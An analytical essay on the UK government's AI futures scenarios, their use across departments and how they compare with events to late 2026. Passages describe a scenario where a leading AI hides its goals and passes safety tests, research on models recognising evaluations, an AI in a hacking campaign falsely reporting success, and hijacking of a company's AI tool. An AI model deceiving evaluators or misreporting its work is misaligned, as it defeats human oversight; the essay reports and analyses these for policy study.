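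Safety writers had also noticed the danger of dependence on companions. In January 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, published a short story in which a superintelligence separates men from women and gives each person a made-to-order companion because it expects this to make them happier. The story is about an AI with slightly wrong goals, but the harm it describes is that people no longer need one another. Few safety researchers took up the subject.

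The evidence of harm is mixed. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may use it more. GO-Science accepted that AI companions might help isolated people, such as some of the elderly. It was more worried about long-term use of systems designed to please, because people who rarely face disagreement get less practice in tolerance and resolving conflicts.

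In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and users who were attached to it protested so strongly that the company restored access for paying customers within days. Nobody had said that GPT-4o was about to cause a catastrophe, but a regulator that needs to withdraw a dangerous model quickly may face similar protests from millions of people who feel that they are losing a friend.

### The verdicts

The table gives the earliest relevant texts found, so both verdicts of "new" are provisional.

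| Risk | UK reports | Safety writing | Other fields | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A breakthrough surprises institutions after a slowdown | 2026 | Shulman and Sandberg, 2010 | Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor, 1962 | Restated |
| Safety work loses momentum | 2023 | Little beyond general discussion of AI winters | Downs, 1972 | Neglected |
| Companies stop calling products AI | 2023 | None on regulation | Press reports of computer scientists avoiding the term, 2005 | New, but minor |
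| Public fear prevents benefits | 2023 | Bostrom, 2002 | Bauer, 1995 | Neglected |
| Dependence on foreign AI | 2023 | Dafoe, 2018 | Hirschman, 1945 | Neglected |
| Job losses reduce tax revenue | 2026 | Dafoe, 2018, on job losses | National Intelligence Council, 2017 | Neglected |
| Job losses reduce demand | 2026 | None | Sismondi, 1819 | New to safety writing |
| Dependence on AI companions | 2024 | Yudkowsky, 2009 | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Neglected |

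Better monitoring may not prevent such surprises. In her book on Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter found that American officials had received many signs of an attack but could not tell them apart from the misleading ones.

### Are these just ordinary policy problems?

A safety researcher could reply that the field was right to leave these subjects alone. Finance ministries worry about tax, central banks about demand, and trade officials about foreign suppliers. They have thousands of staff and decades of experience, so a few extra researchers would make little difference. Far fewer people work on controlling a deceptive AI system. None of the risks in the table would kill everyone by itself, and none clearly meets GO-Science's definition of existential risk.

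This is a good argument about how safety researchers should spend their time, but it works less well as advice to a government, which has to deal with all of these problems at once and with the same people. The official inquiry into COVID-19 found that Britain had stopped some of its pandemic planning because it needed the staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Mass unemployment caused by AI could similarly leave a government less ready for a more dangerous system if it took up ministers' attention while that system was being developed.

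The idea that everyday harms make extreme ones harder to manage was not new. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had made a general version of this argument in 2022, when they wrote that polarisation and distrust could weaken the response to other catastrophes. But the argument is too broad, because it applies to almost any problem. Bad roads and long hospital waiting lists also use up money and patience, but they are not considered existential risks.

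The connection to AI safety is strongest where a problem removes something a government would need in an AI emergency. Late access does this because officials can't test or study a model they don't have. A slump that breaks up safety teams does too, because the teams would take years to rebuild. Dependence on AI companions could delay a shutdown, but a determined government could probably force one through. Public fear might even help by making strict rules easier to pass.

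The case for the economic loop depends on timing. In the 2026 set, the loop does the most damage in Transformation Economy, where AI systems generally do what their operators intend. In Take-Off, where they don't, the economy is booming. GO-Science came closest to combining the two problems in a few sentences of its outlook to 2040 for Transformation Economy. They describe how full automation of AI research could suddenly produce systems that far outperform experts and are much harder to control, in a country already short of jobs and tax revenue.

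## What did officials do with the scenarios?

Officials discussed the scenarios in workshops, tested plans against them and, in at least one department, rewrote them to suit their own field. On 24 November 2023, three weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, GO-Science tried out the first set with some permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run government departments. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, described the session four days later in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

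McLean thought the "Wild West" scenario was probably the most challenging for officials, because a government can put pressure on four or five large companies more easily than on an "anthill" of small ones. One person in the discussion was content to leave the problem to the market, while another thought regulators would have to design AI systems to regulate other AI systems. McLean planned to take the scenarios to departments across Whitehall over the following year.

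### Backcasting, stress tests and shocks

Backcasting is one of three exercises that the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) recommends. A team describes the future it wants in 2030 and works backwards to the present, asking what would need to happen at each date. It then separates the steps it controls from those it can only influence. GO-Science's first report offered two versions of the exercise. A team with a broad strategy can write a preferred scenario from scratch, while a team with less influence can take the existing scenarios and change only the parts that Britain could alter.

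Backcasting can also produce a list of warning signs on the way to a bad future, but nobody knows which signs to list for the worst outcomes. McLean told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that she could describe in detail how one case of swine flu might become a pandemic. Scientists had no comparable account of how AI might lead to a catastrophe.

In stress testing, a team takes a policy and asks the same four questions about it in every scenario: what would make it easier or harder to deliver, whether it would count as a success in 2030, who would gain or lose, and what officials would need to start, stop or change now. If the policy works in only one scenario, the team has to ask how confident it is that this scenario will happen.

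In the shock exercise, the team imagines that a policy fails, a trend stops or something unexpected happens, and then checks whether its plans would survive. The Government Office for Science gave the same three example shocks in 2026 as in its first report, and one is now slightly dated. The office still presents universal support for common safety standards as a surprise, although allies already share such standards in the Augmented Growth scenario.

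### One policy in five futures

To see how a stress test works, suppose Britain required developers to submit their most capable models to the AI Security Institute before release, and let ministers block any model that failed the institute's tests. The institute has already tested some models before release, but by agreement with the developers.

The policy works best in the Augmented Growth scenario. Several American companies make the leading systems, allies agree on standards, and researchers can partly verify how a model reasons, so British testers would know whom to deal with and what to look for. Even here, one test before release isn't enough, because developers regularly retrain the systems afterwards. Within a year, hospitals and banks might be using a model quite different from the one that passed.

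Testing also works in Slow Burn, but there is less of it to do because developers concentrate on turning existing models into products. The institute probably sees fewer major new models and has more time for each. Laboratory tests would miss many of the remaining harms. A companion app could seem harmless in a week of testing and still leave a teenager with fewer friends after two years. Ministers might be tempted to close the testing team, which would leave them without it if a sudden breakthrough came.

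In Open Frontier, the policy largely fails as a barrier. Many of the strongest systems are Chinese open-weight models, and Western rules barely constrain their developers. Anyone can also remove a model's safeguards after it passes the test. Some rogue systems arise from failures among many interacting agents, which a test of a single model might not reveal. But the institute could study open models closely without permission, and warn power companies about what attackers could now do.

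In Transformation Economy, the leading models generally obey their operators and would probably pass a safety test, but the main damage comes from unemployment, which the test doesn't measure. Testing could even increase unemployment, since GO-Science expects organisations to give secure systems more autonomy and therefore to replace more workers. Ministers would also find it hard to block a model that much of the economy depended on.

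The policy could do most harm in Take-Off, where the leading system hides its goals and might well pass the test, leaving ministers with too much confidence in it. A test required only at public release also misses some of the most dangerous uses, because the developers are already using the system for their own research and the American government has it months before Britain does.

A team that worked through these answers would probably keep the policy but revise it. It could require new tests after major updates, pay for continuous monitoring of open models, and seek an agreement with Washington on access to systems that companies use only internally. Of these changes, the agreement matters most in Take-Off, but it is also the one Britain has the least power to secure. Unemployment would need a separate policy. Another team might reach different conclusions, for instance if it assumed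 that a British refusal would prompt other governments to reassess a model.

The shock exercise reveals another weakness. One of GO-Science's examples is that safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general system in every use. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 uses, and testers run it 10,000 times. The chance that they see nothing wrong is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90, or about 90%.

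If people then use the model 100 million times a day, the failure happens about 1,000 times a day, so the policy would also need a way to report failures after release and quickly withdraw a model.

### The health department's version

The most detailed public account of a department using the scenarios comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, in a case study that the Government Office for Science published with the 2026 set. The department's officials assumed that AI would be highly capable and focused on how well Britain could deploy it, govern it and benefit from it, whether or not it was developed in Britain.

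Officials kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. They compared how the scenarios would affect the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people from the AI sector and other officials about whether the scenarios were credible and complete. They sorted the answers by theme and revised the scenarios.

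The interviews were a good idea, because an outsider may point out a factor missing from the grid. Dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier was more questionable. In both, people resist some uses of AI in healthcare, and AI has little effect on employment in the health sector. A hospital plan that relies on AI to save staff time most needs testing against futures like these, where AI may not save that time. Open Frontier also includes frequent cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 led the NHS to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, so hospitals have good reason to consider that scenario.

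The department also changed the meaning of some uncertainties. In the health version, security came to mean whether governance could manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". A team that starts from this question will probably spend more time on regulation than on a system that deceives its operators. The department may therefore have lost some of what officials had learned from safety researchers, although it kept the Take-Off scenario.

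The case study describes the method but not the results. It does not identify any strategy the department tested, any weakness it found or any plan it changed.

### Did any decision change?

In 2026 the Government Office for Science wrote that the first scenarios were in regular demand and that departments had used them widely, including to stress-test policies. But it named no decision that changed as a result. No such decision appears in McLean's evidence or in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news report on the new set. There is no public account of the AI Security Institute using the scenarios to choose its own research.

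Wide use of the scenarios is weak evidence of influence, because the public record would look much the same whether or not the workshops changed anything. Advice to ministers is normally confidential, and a minister who changes a policy rarely credits a workshop. Scenarios might also stop a bad idea before anyone announces it.

One visible decision arguably went against the scenarios. In January 2024, GO-Science had called stronger international collaboration a "low regret" step. In February 2025, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the joint declaration at the AI summit in Paris. The government said the text was too vague on global governance and didn't do enough on national security, so it was not rejecting cooperation in general. Still, the decision shows no clear sign of influence from the scenarios.

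If the scenarios had any effect, it may have been on research. GO-Science acknowledged that it was unsure how automation would affect productivity and growth, and pointed to further analysis by the government's AI and the Future of Work Unit and a planned AI Economics Institute. The scenarios may have helped to identify questions for these bodies, but job losses were already a prominent political worry, and GO-Science did not claim credit for either body.

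The Lords committee that heard McLean reported in February 2024 that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee wanted more attention to opportunities and to near-term security and social risks, and warned that Britain might otherwise come to depend on foreign technology firms. Dependence is also a theme of the scenarios, but the committee had taken evidence for months and could easily have got the idea elsewhere.

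### What did the public workshops add?

GO-Science commissioned a research company, Thinks, to find out how the public would react to the first scenarios. Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions about AI. At the first workshop, in person, participants discussed the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints, considered the five scenarios, and then revisited their priorities. At the second, online, they reviewed the researchers' findings from the first and discussed who should act on the risks.

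| 2023 scenario | Main hope | Main fear | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Medical advances | Serious accidents and misuse | Largely plausible; some felt it had already started |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Easier work | Job losses and inequality | Inevitable, though a few expected only "teething problems" |
| AI "Wild West" | Help with daily life and health | Sophisticated fraud that is hard to police | Somewhat plausible if government regulates badly |
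| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Better assistants and safer driverless cars | Loss of human autonomy | Mixed views |
| AI Disappoints | Avoiding the dangers of the other four | Wasted resources | Divided |

The participants preferred the AI Disappoints scenario, but it was McLean's least favourite. She told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that it would send everyone back to spreadsheets and Google. She was thinking of the benefits Britain would lose, while the participants were relieved that society and jobs would survive. Backcasting starts from a preferred future, so if officials choose that future by themselves, they may plan for one that many people don't want.

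Safety researchers already knew that the public wanted caution. In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 82% of Americans agreed that AI or robots needed careful management. The British workshops gave more detail about people's reasons and whom they held responsible. Participants expected government to regulate AI firms, protect jobs and use taxes to pay for retraining.

The most useful comment was about the economy. When participants discussed AI Disrupts the Workforce, they were confused about how growth could continue if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. GO-Science later included this fall in demand in Transformation Economy. There is no evidence that the comment prompted this, and an economist could have made the same point, but in this case the public did supply something that safety writing lacked.

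Some other reactions may have come from the scenario material. In the main summary of Knife's Edge, the AI system may be too general for anyone to evaluate in every use. In the summary printed with the workshop findings, it may be able to "bypass safety systems", which is much more alarming. One participant worried that AI could get smarter than people and "bypass security". That participant may have been repeating the second summary, if it was shown at the workshop.

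The Government Office for Science admitted that the exercise was smaller and faster than it should have been. It consisted of discussions with 32 people, and even a random poll of that size would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The experts the Office consulted wanted a large public dialogue to inform AI regulation. Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic (2026), researchers at Ipsos, later ran a government-supported dialogue that took each participant about 13.5 hours, but it was about AI skills.

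### Fifteen months unpublished

On 28 April 2025, the UK Government added the January 2024 report to its web page for the summit papers. It gave no reason for the delay. Until then, the public could read only short versions of the scenarios, not the full narratives, the workshop findings or the instructions for the three exercises.

The general election of July 2024 may have contributed to the delay, but the pre-election restrictions on official announcements lasted only about six weeks, and GO-Science had had about four months to publish before they began. New ministers may have wanted to review their predecessors' papers, or nobody may have thought publication urgent once departments could use the scenarios. Such delays are not unusual. Seaman and colleagues finished their work in March 2025, and the government published it ten months later.

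The delay probably did little harm to officials, but it did more to others, including the businesses and local authorities that GO-Science had suggested might use the scenarios. Its template for backcasting had columns for "Now", "Next year", 2025, 2027 and 2030, but it was already 2025 when they received it, so two of the columns covered the same year. Researchers also lost more than a year in which they could have criticised the full report.

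In May 2024 the science ministry, DSIT (2024), published another official account of AI risk, the first version of the scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The review's advisory panel had members from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, and McLean had expected to be the British member. The review covered the evidence on capabilities and risks, but a local authority that wanted to test a plan against several futures still needed scenarios.

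### Is a shared baseline worth having?

GO-Science took its accounts of catastrophe mostly from the original safety research, so a sceptic could argue that officials should have read that research instead. A minister may also mistake the official summary of it for an independent assessment.

Most permanent secretaries were unlikely to read long forum posts about deceptive AI. They also needed a fair account of the disagreements, which is hard to get from researchers who have taken a side. McLean described GO-Science's 2023 risk paper to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee as "honest brokerage" because it set out what people on different sides believed.

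Departments also benefit from considering the same futures. Suppose the Treasury expects AI to raise tax revenue, the education department trains young people for junior office jobs, and the welfare department plans for stable unemployment. Each plan may look sensible alone, but all three fail in the Transformation Economy scenario. Testing them against it together lets officials see this and ask who would pay for the extra benefits when revenue falls. This is useful even if every risk in the scenario is already well known. The UK Government wanted something similar between countries. It said one of the summit's main objectives was a shared understanding of emerging risks, which could inform how each nation managed them.

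It is less clear that departments shared the baseline. The health department used three of the five scenarios and redefined some of the uncertainties. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the head of a Cabinet Office foresight team suggested three scenarios of their own for the next five years. GO-Science encourages specialised versions, and a hospital manager may well need different details from a government statistician. But if one department leaves out Slow Burn and another leaves out Take-Off, their results are hard to combine. Departments could avoid this by testing their main plans against all five scenarios before adapting the scenarios.

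A shared baseline also passes its mistakes on to every department that uses it. GO-Science's scenarios left out the possibility that a small group might use obedient AI to seize power, so those departments may all overlook that danger. If they had worked separately, their plans would have fitted together less well, but one of them might have thought of it.

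## How have the scenarios fared against events?

Readers can check whether events have stayed within the range that a set of scenarios covers, and whether the explicit judgements that officials made outside the scenarios have held. A single scenario that fails to come true is not a mistake, because it was not a prediction. In the 2023 set, "plausible" meant that the experts consulted generally felt a future could happen, so an event outside all five scenarios counts against the set.

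The scenarios are set in 2030, but events can show years earlier that the one with the least capable AI underestimated progress, because AI rarely loses an ability once companies are selling it. It is still too early to tell whether the one with the most capable AI overestimated progress.

### The judgements of 2023

In *Future risks of frontier AI*, the UK government reported that experts, on balance, did not expect open-source models to catch up with the leading companies. This expectation has held so far, as the best open-weight models in late 2026 are still some months behind. The experts had reasoned that academics and volunteers could not afford the computing power, but the groups that came closest were well-funded Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The experts also did not estimate how small the gap might be. In 2026 GO-Science wrote that a lag of three months still matters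 in the race between developers but is "almost nothing" for the spread of AI through society. A lag that short usually matters little for criminal use as well, because criminals can wait.

Officials also expected other rich companies, possibly Amazon and Apple, to become leading AI developers within 18 months. GO-Science's 2026 list of leading developers includes neither. The newcomers are xAI and three Chinese companies. Meta, which officials counted among the leaders in 2023, is no longer listed.

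The UK government cited an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026, which could hold back more capable models. By 2026, GO-Science was citing a later date, some time before 2030, for using up public human-written text. Meanwhile, developers had made their largest recent gains in the training that follows a model's initial training on that text. Training a model to reason takes much less human writing. Officials had rightly called the matter uncertain and mentioned synthetic data as a possible way around the shortage, but at least two of their five scenarios relied on a shortage to explain why progress slowed or narrowed.

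The scenarios also stated that capable autonomous agents would need "substantial research". In 2023 the best-known agent, AutoGPT, often got stuck in a loop of asking itself questions. The research then progressed quickly. Jarred Sumner's "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. The judgement was correct, but it gave no date, so a reader in 2023 could have expected capable agents in two years or in twenty.

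METR's task lengths, which GO-Science cited, give a better idea of the speed. The number of doublings between March 2024 (4 minutes) and February 2026 (12 hours, or 720 minutes) is

log₂(720 ÷ 4) ≈ 7.5,

or one about every three months. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, 4 minutes would have become only 39 minutes by February 2026. Both endpoints are rough, so the true pace may have been somewhat slower than three months, but it was clearly much faster than seven.

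GO-Science warned that these measurements don't imply equal autonomy in real work, and newer figures support the warning. OpenAI's "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. METR had measured roughly the same success rate eight months earlier on tasks several times as long. The share completed by OpenAI's agents had still doubled since March, from 23%. It varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

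### The turning points for 2025

In the full version of the first scenarios, the Government Office for Science suggested events in 2025 that might lead to each future. These events were illustrations, but they are among the most specific claims in the set, and they can now be compared with what happened that year.

| 2023 scenario | Turning point suggested for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
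| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips | No war cut off the supply |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Specialised AI earns better returns than general-purpose AI | General-purpose assistants dominated; ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states sell cheap, capable AI worldwide | In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that cost far less to train than its Western rivals |
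| AI "Wild West" | Criminals sell tools for phishing and identity theft built on open models | They had been selling such tools since 2023 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A breakthrough in model architecture ends worries about scaling | Reasoning models revived progress, mostly through new training methods |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A medical breakthrough by AI wins over the public | No discovery had that effect |

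The closest match is between the "Wild West" scenario and DeepSeek. The scenario had the right year, the low price and the caution of many Western users, but its explanation was less accurate. GO-Science had imagined authoritarian states learning from the data they collected through surveillance and public services, whereas DeepSeek stood out for training its models efficiently and letting anyone download them.

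### The slow case of 2023

The capability half of the AI Disappoints scenario can no longer come true. In the scenario, AI in 2030 still struggles with multi-step tasks such as complex reasoning, and people usually have to supervise it closely. That was a reasonable low estimate in October 2023, when the UK government noted in the same paper that GPT-4 had scored in the bottom fifth on a mathematics competition for American school pupils. Less than three years later, AFP (July 2026) reported in "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest" that two Chinese companies' systems had scored full marks on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

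The financial half of AI Disappoints could still come true. In that scenario investors leave because AI is weak, and in the 2026 scenario Slow Burn a market correction arrives in 2028 as progress slows. An index of chip stocks did lose a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026) in "Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...". But investors were worried about financing, returns and the politics of data centres, Reuters (November 2026) reported in "Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year", and AI was proving famous theorems in the same weeks. None of the 2026 scenarios combines a slump with rapid progress, although GO-Science noted in its annex that a downturn would not stop severe risks from appearing.

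### The lowest level for 2030

The lowest level of the 2026 capability scale is meant to describe AI in 2030 after a slowdown. GO-Science wrote that AI at this level supports discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs" and remains poor at producing new insights. The first serious challenge to this description came twelve weeks after publication.

- **Fluid flow, September:** About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, according to Live Science (September 2026) in "Why would you ruin your career?". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.
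- **Hard computing problems, October:** Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...", overturned two standard assumptions about how slow certain calculations must be. An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof, as Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that month, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it.
- **The Riemann hypothesis, November:** Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis".
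- **Minimum spanning trees, November:** Three computer scientists published a faster way to find the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", according to Scott Aaronson (November 2026) in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

People posed all four problems, some of them long ago, so none of the results counts as autonomous on the strictest reading, which requires AI to choose the question too. All four also build on human mathematics. The Riemann proof fails a looser test as well, because Alpöge steered the early work. The result on spanning trees passes any ordinary test of whether the AI had the idea, and the computing result comes close. Whether the Navier–Stokes proof passes depends on whose account of the method is right.

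After this, it would be hard to argue that AI in 2030 might still be poor at producing new insights in mathematics. GO-Science partly anticipated this, since AI "far outperforms" experts in mathematics in its middle trajectory. In the slow trajectory, AI also beats experts where a computer can check the answer, but the examples are software, cybersecurity and optimisation, with no mention of mathematics. This omission is odd, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language as reliably as almost anything else.

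The scenarios' lower bound on AI capability has held up better outside mathematics. OpenAI's "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (November 2026) reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on designs by the company's model could bind to five targets. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. This is close to the support for drug discovery that GO-Science described at the lowest level. Epoch AI set six recent models tasks from its own research for "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings, all of which fits the slow trajectory.

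In late 2026, AI is already past the 2030 minimum in one field and near or below it in others. A single score from 1 to 5, even an average, would hide these differences.

The slow trajectory also looks low on coding. It has AI writing nearly all code by 2030, but Anthropic's model wrote over 90% of the code contributed at the company in September 2026, according to "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (Infobae, October 2026). An AI developer is not a typical employer, and other firms may take years to follow, but the remaining gap is mainly in adoption.

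### Which risks have appeared?

GO-Science set the test-aware AI of Knife's Edge near 2030 and made it something close to general intelligence. Much weaker models were recognising tests by 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. If one of each were drawn at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Later that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators that it thought they were testing it. Good test results were therefore already weaker evidence than they looked about five years before the scenario's date, though this doesn't mean that either model was hiding something.

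AI-run hacking also came early. In 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which, as GO-Science noted, AI had automated 80–90% of the work. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, and the model sometimes produced false reports of success. The British security assessment of 2023 was narrowly right to call fully automated hacking by 2025 "unlikely".

The largest theft of 2026 took a different form. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea ("FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...", The Record, November 2026). The hackers did this partly by hijacking one of Binance's own AI tools. Criminals can take over a company's agents even in Slow Burn, the second mildest of the 2026 scenarios on security, after Augmented Growth. GO-Science deserves some credit for including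 this risk, since much writing on AI and crime concentrates on the attacker's tools.

The scenarios involving biological weapons are harder to assess because nothing on the scale they describe has happened. "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models in the trial were a year older than those on sale by the time of GO-Science's rewrite, and the participants were beginners, so the result is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a newer system.

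Evidence on jobs is thinner than the scenarios might lead one to expect. GO-Science found sharper slowdowns in hiring for junior roles and for jobs more exposed to AI, but little robust evidence that AI had caused them. Only about a quarter of British firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms less than a third of employees did. American data point in several directions:

- Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its recent range, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) in "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...". A boom from automation should eventually push this up.
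- Pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the International Business Times (December 2026) reported in "Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...". This resembles the shift from workers to owners in Take-Off, but other causes could produce it.
- Undergraduate enrolment in computing fell by more than 12% in a year, according to Business Standard (October 2026) in "Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs". Students may be reacting to what they expect as much as to what has happened.

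The mass unemployment in Transformation Economy begins in 2029, so none of this confirms or rules it out.

Officials were right to include elections in the scenarios but, at least in the American example, probably wrong about who would misuse AI in them. In the full report on the first scenarios, the Government Office for Science treated elections mainly as a target for misuse, and in Slow Burn hostile states send persuasive agents to talk to voters. In the US midterms of November 2026, it was domestic campaigns that openly spent money on AI-generated ads. Nieman Lab's "Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads..." (November 2026) put the total at more than 3,000 times that of 2024. Some of the ads were harmless substitutes for stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

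AI was also a campaign issue. WilmerHale's "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026) described candidates of both parties running on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. GO-Science had foreseen populist parties opposing AI, and had discussed energy mostly as an environmental problem or a limit on growth, which are less immediate grievances than a household's bill. But AI has not become the decisive issue it is in Transformation Economy. According to Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026), it didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

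### What did the 2023 scenarios leave out?

China's lead in open-weight models might look like an obvious omission, but the "Wild West" contained most of it.

The turn in American policy is a better candidate for something the scenarios missed. By 2026 GO-Science was describing a shift from putting safety first to putting growth first, with less regulation. None of the five short scenarios of 2023 includes such a reversal. In Knife's Edge, governments and companies spend the decade promising to work together on safety, and some of them do. The policy-off rule didn't prevent the drafters from including an American reversal. They came closest in a wildcard called "Global dissonance", in which countries fight over trade and chips and disregard safety to build more capable AI. That wildcard had partly come true within about 15 months of the Bletchley summit.

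American policy may also change again. After the midterms, Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. A scenario with a single American policy through 2030 probably assumes too much stability.

Two other developments were missing from the short scenarios, and both concern how progress reaches the world:

- **Reasoning models:** In 2023 the UK government described two main expert views of the route to more general AI. Either developers would keep adding computing power and data to existing designs, or they would need new designs and better hardware. Much of the progress since then has come from training existing designs to work through a problem before answering, which fits neither view neatly.
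- **Unreleased models:** In Knife's Edge and Unpredictable Advanced AI, the strongest system becomes a public concern after somebody launches it. In October 2026 a model that the public couldn't use overturned two basic assumptions in computer science. GO-Science corrected this in Take-Off.

### The cost of a low floor

Most of the risks that officials flagged in 2023 have appeared in some form, but the low end of their capability range was too low. By 2025, AI had already surpassed the weakest systems they imagined for 2030. It had also overtaken the OECD's lowest path, and it began to overtake the low end of the 2026 scenarios within months.

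One cause is probably the delay between gathering evidence and publishing it, which matters more when AI abilities double every few months. Another may be the wish to include a future that sceptical experts would accept. That wish is legitimate, and the sceptics had good arguments in 2023 about unreliable models and limited data, but a low-progress scenario that satisfies them can be obsolete before a department has finished using it.

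An official who took the date in Knife's Edge literally would have lost time, expecting to need better tests towards 2030 when evaluators needed them in 2025. Knowing the names of the risks would not have helped the official judge when to have the tests ready. That required dates, and the scenarios tied the most worrying behaviour to a level of general ability that turned out not to be necessary for it.

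Slow Burn still has some use despite its low floor for AI capability, because its account of cautious employers, legal limits and public opposition could apply to much stronger AI. But none of the five 2026 scenarios combines strong AI with low adoption. A scenario in which AI proves theorems while three-quarters of British firms don't use it would look more like late 2026 than any of the five.

GO-Science could also update the lowest capability level in its scenarios without rewriting the narratives. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses tests of leading models released between 2022 and October 2025, with some open-source models for comparison. If officials checked that level against results like these every six months, they would at least know when a slow-progress scenario was no longer possible.
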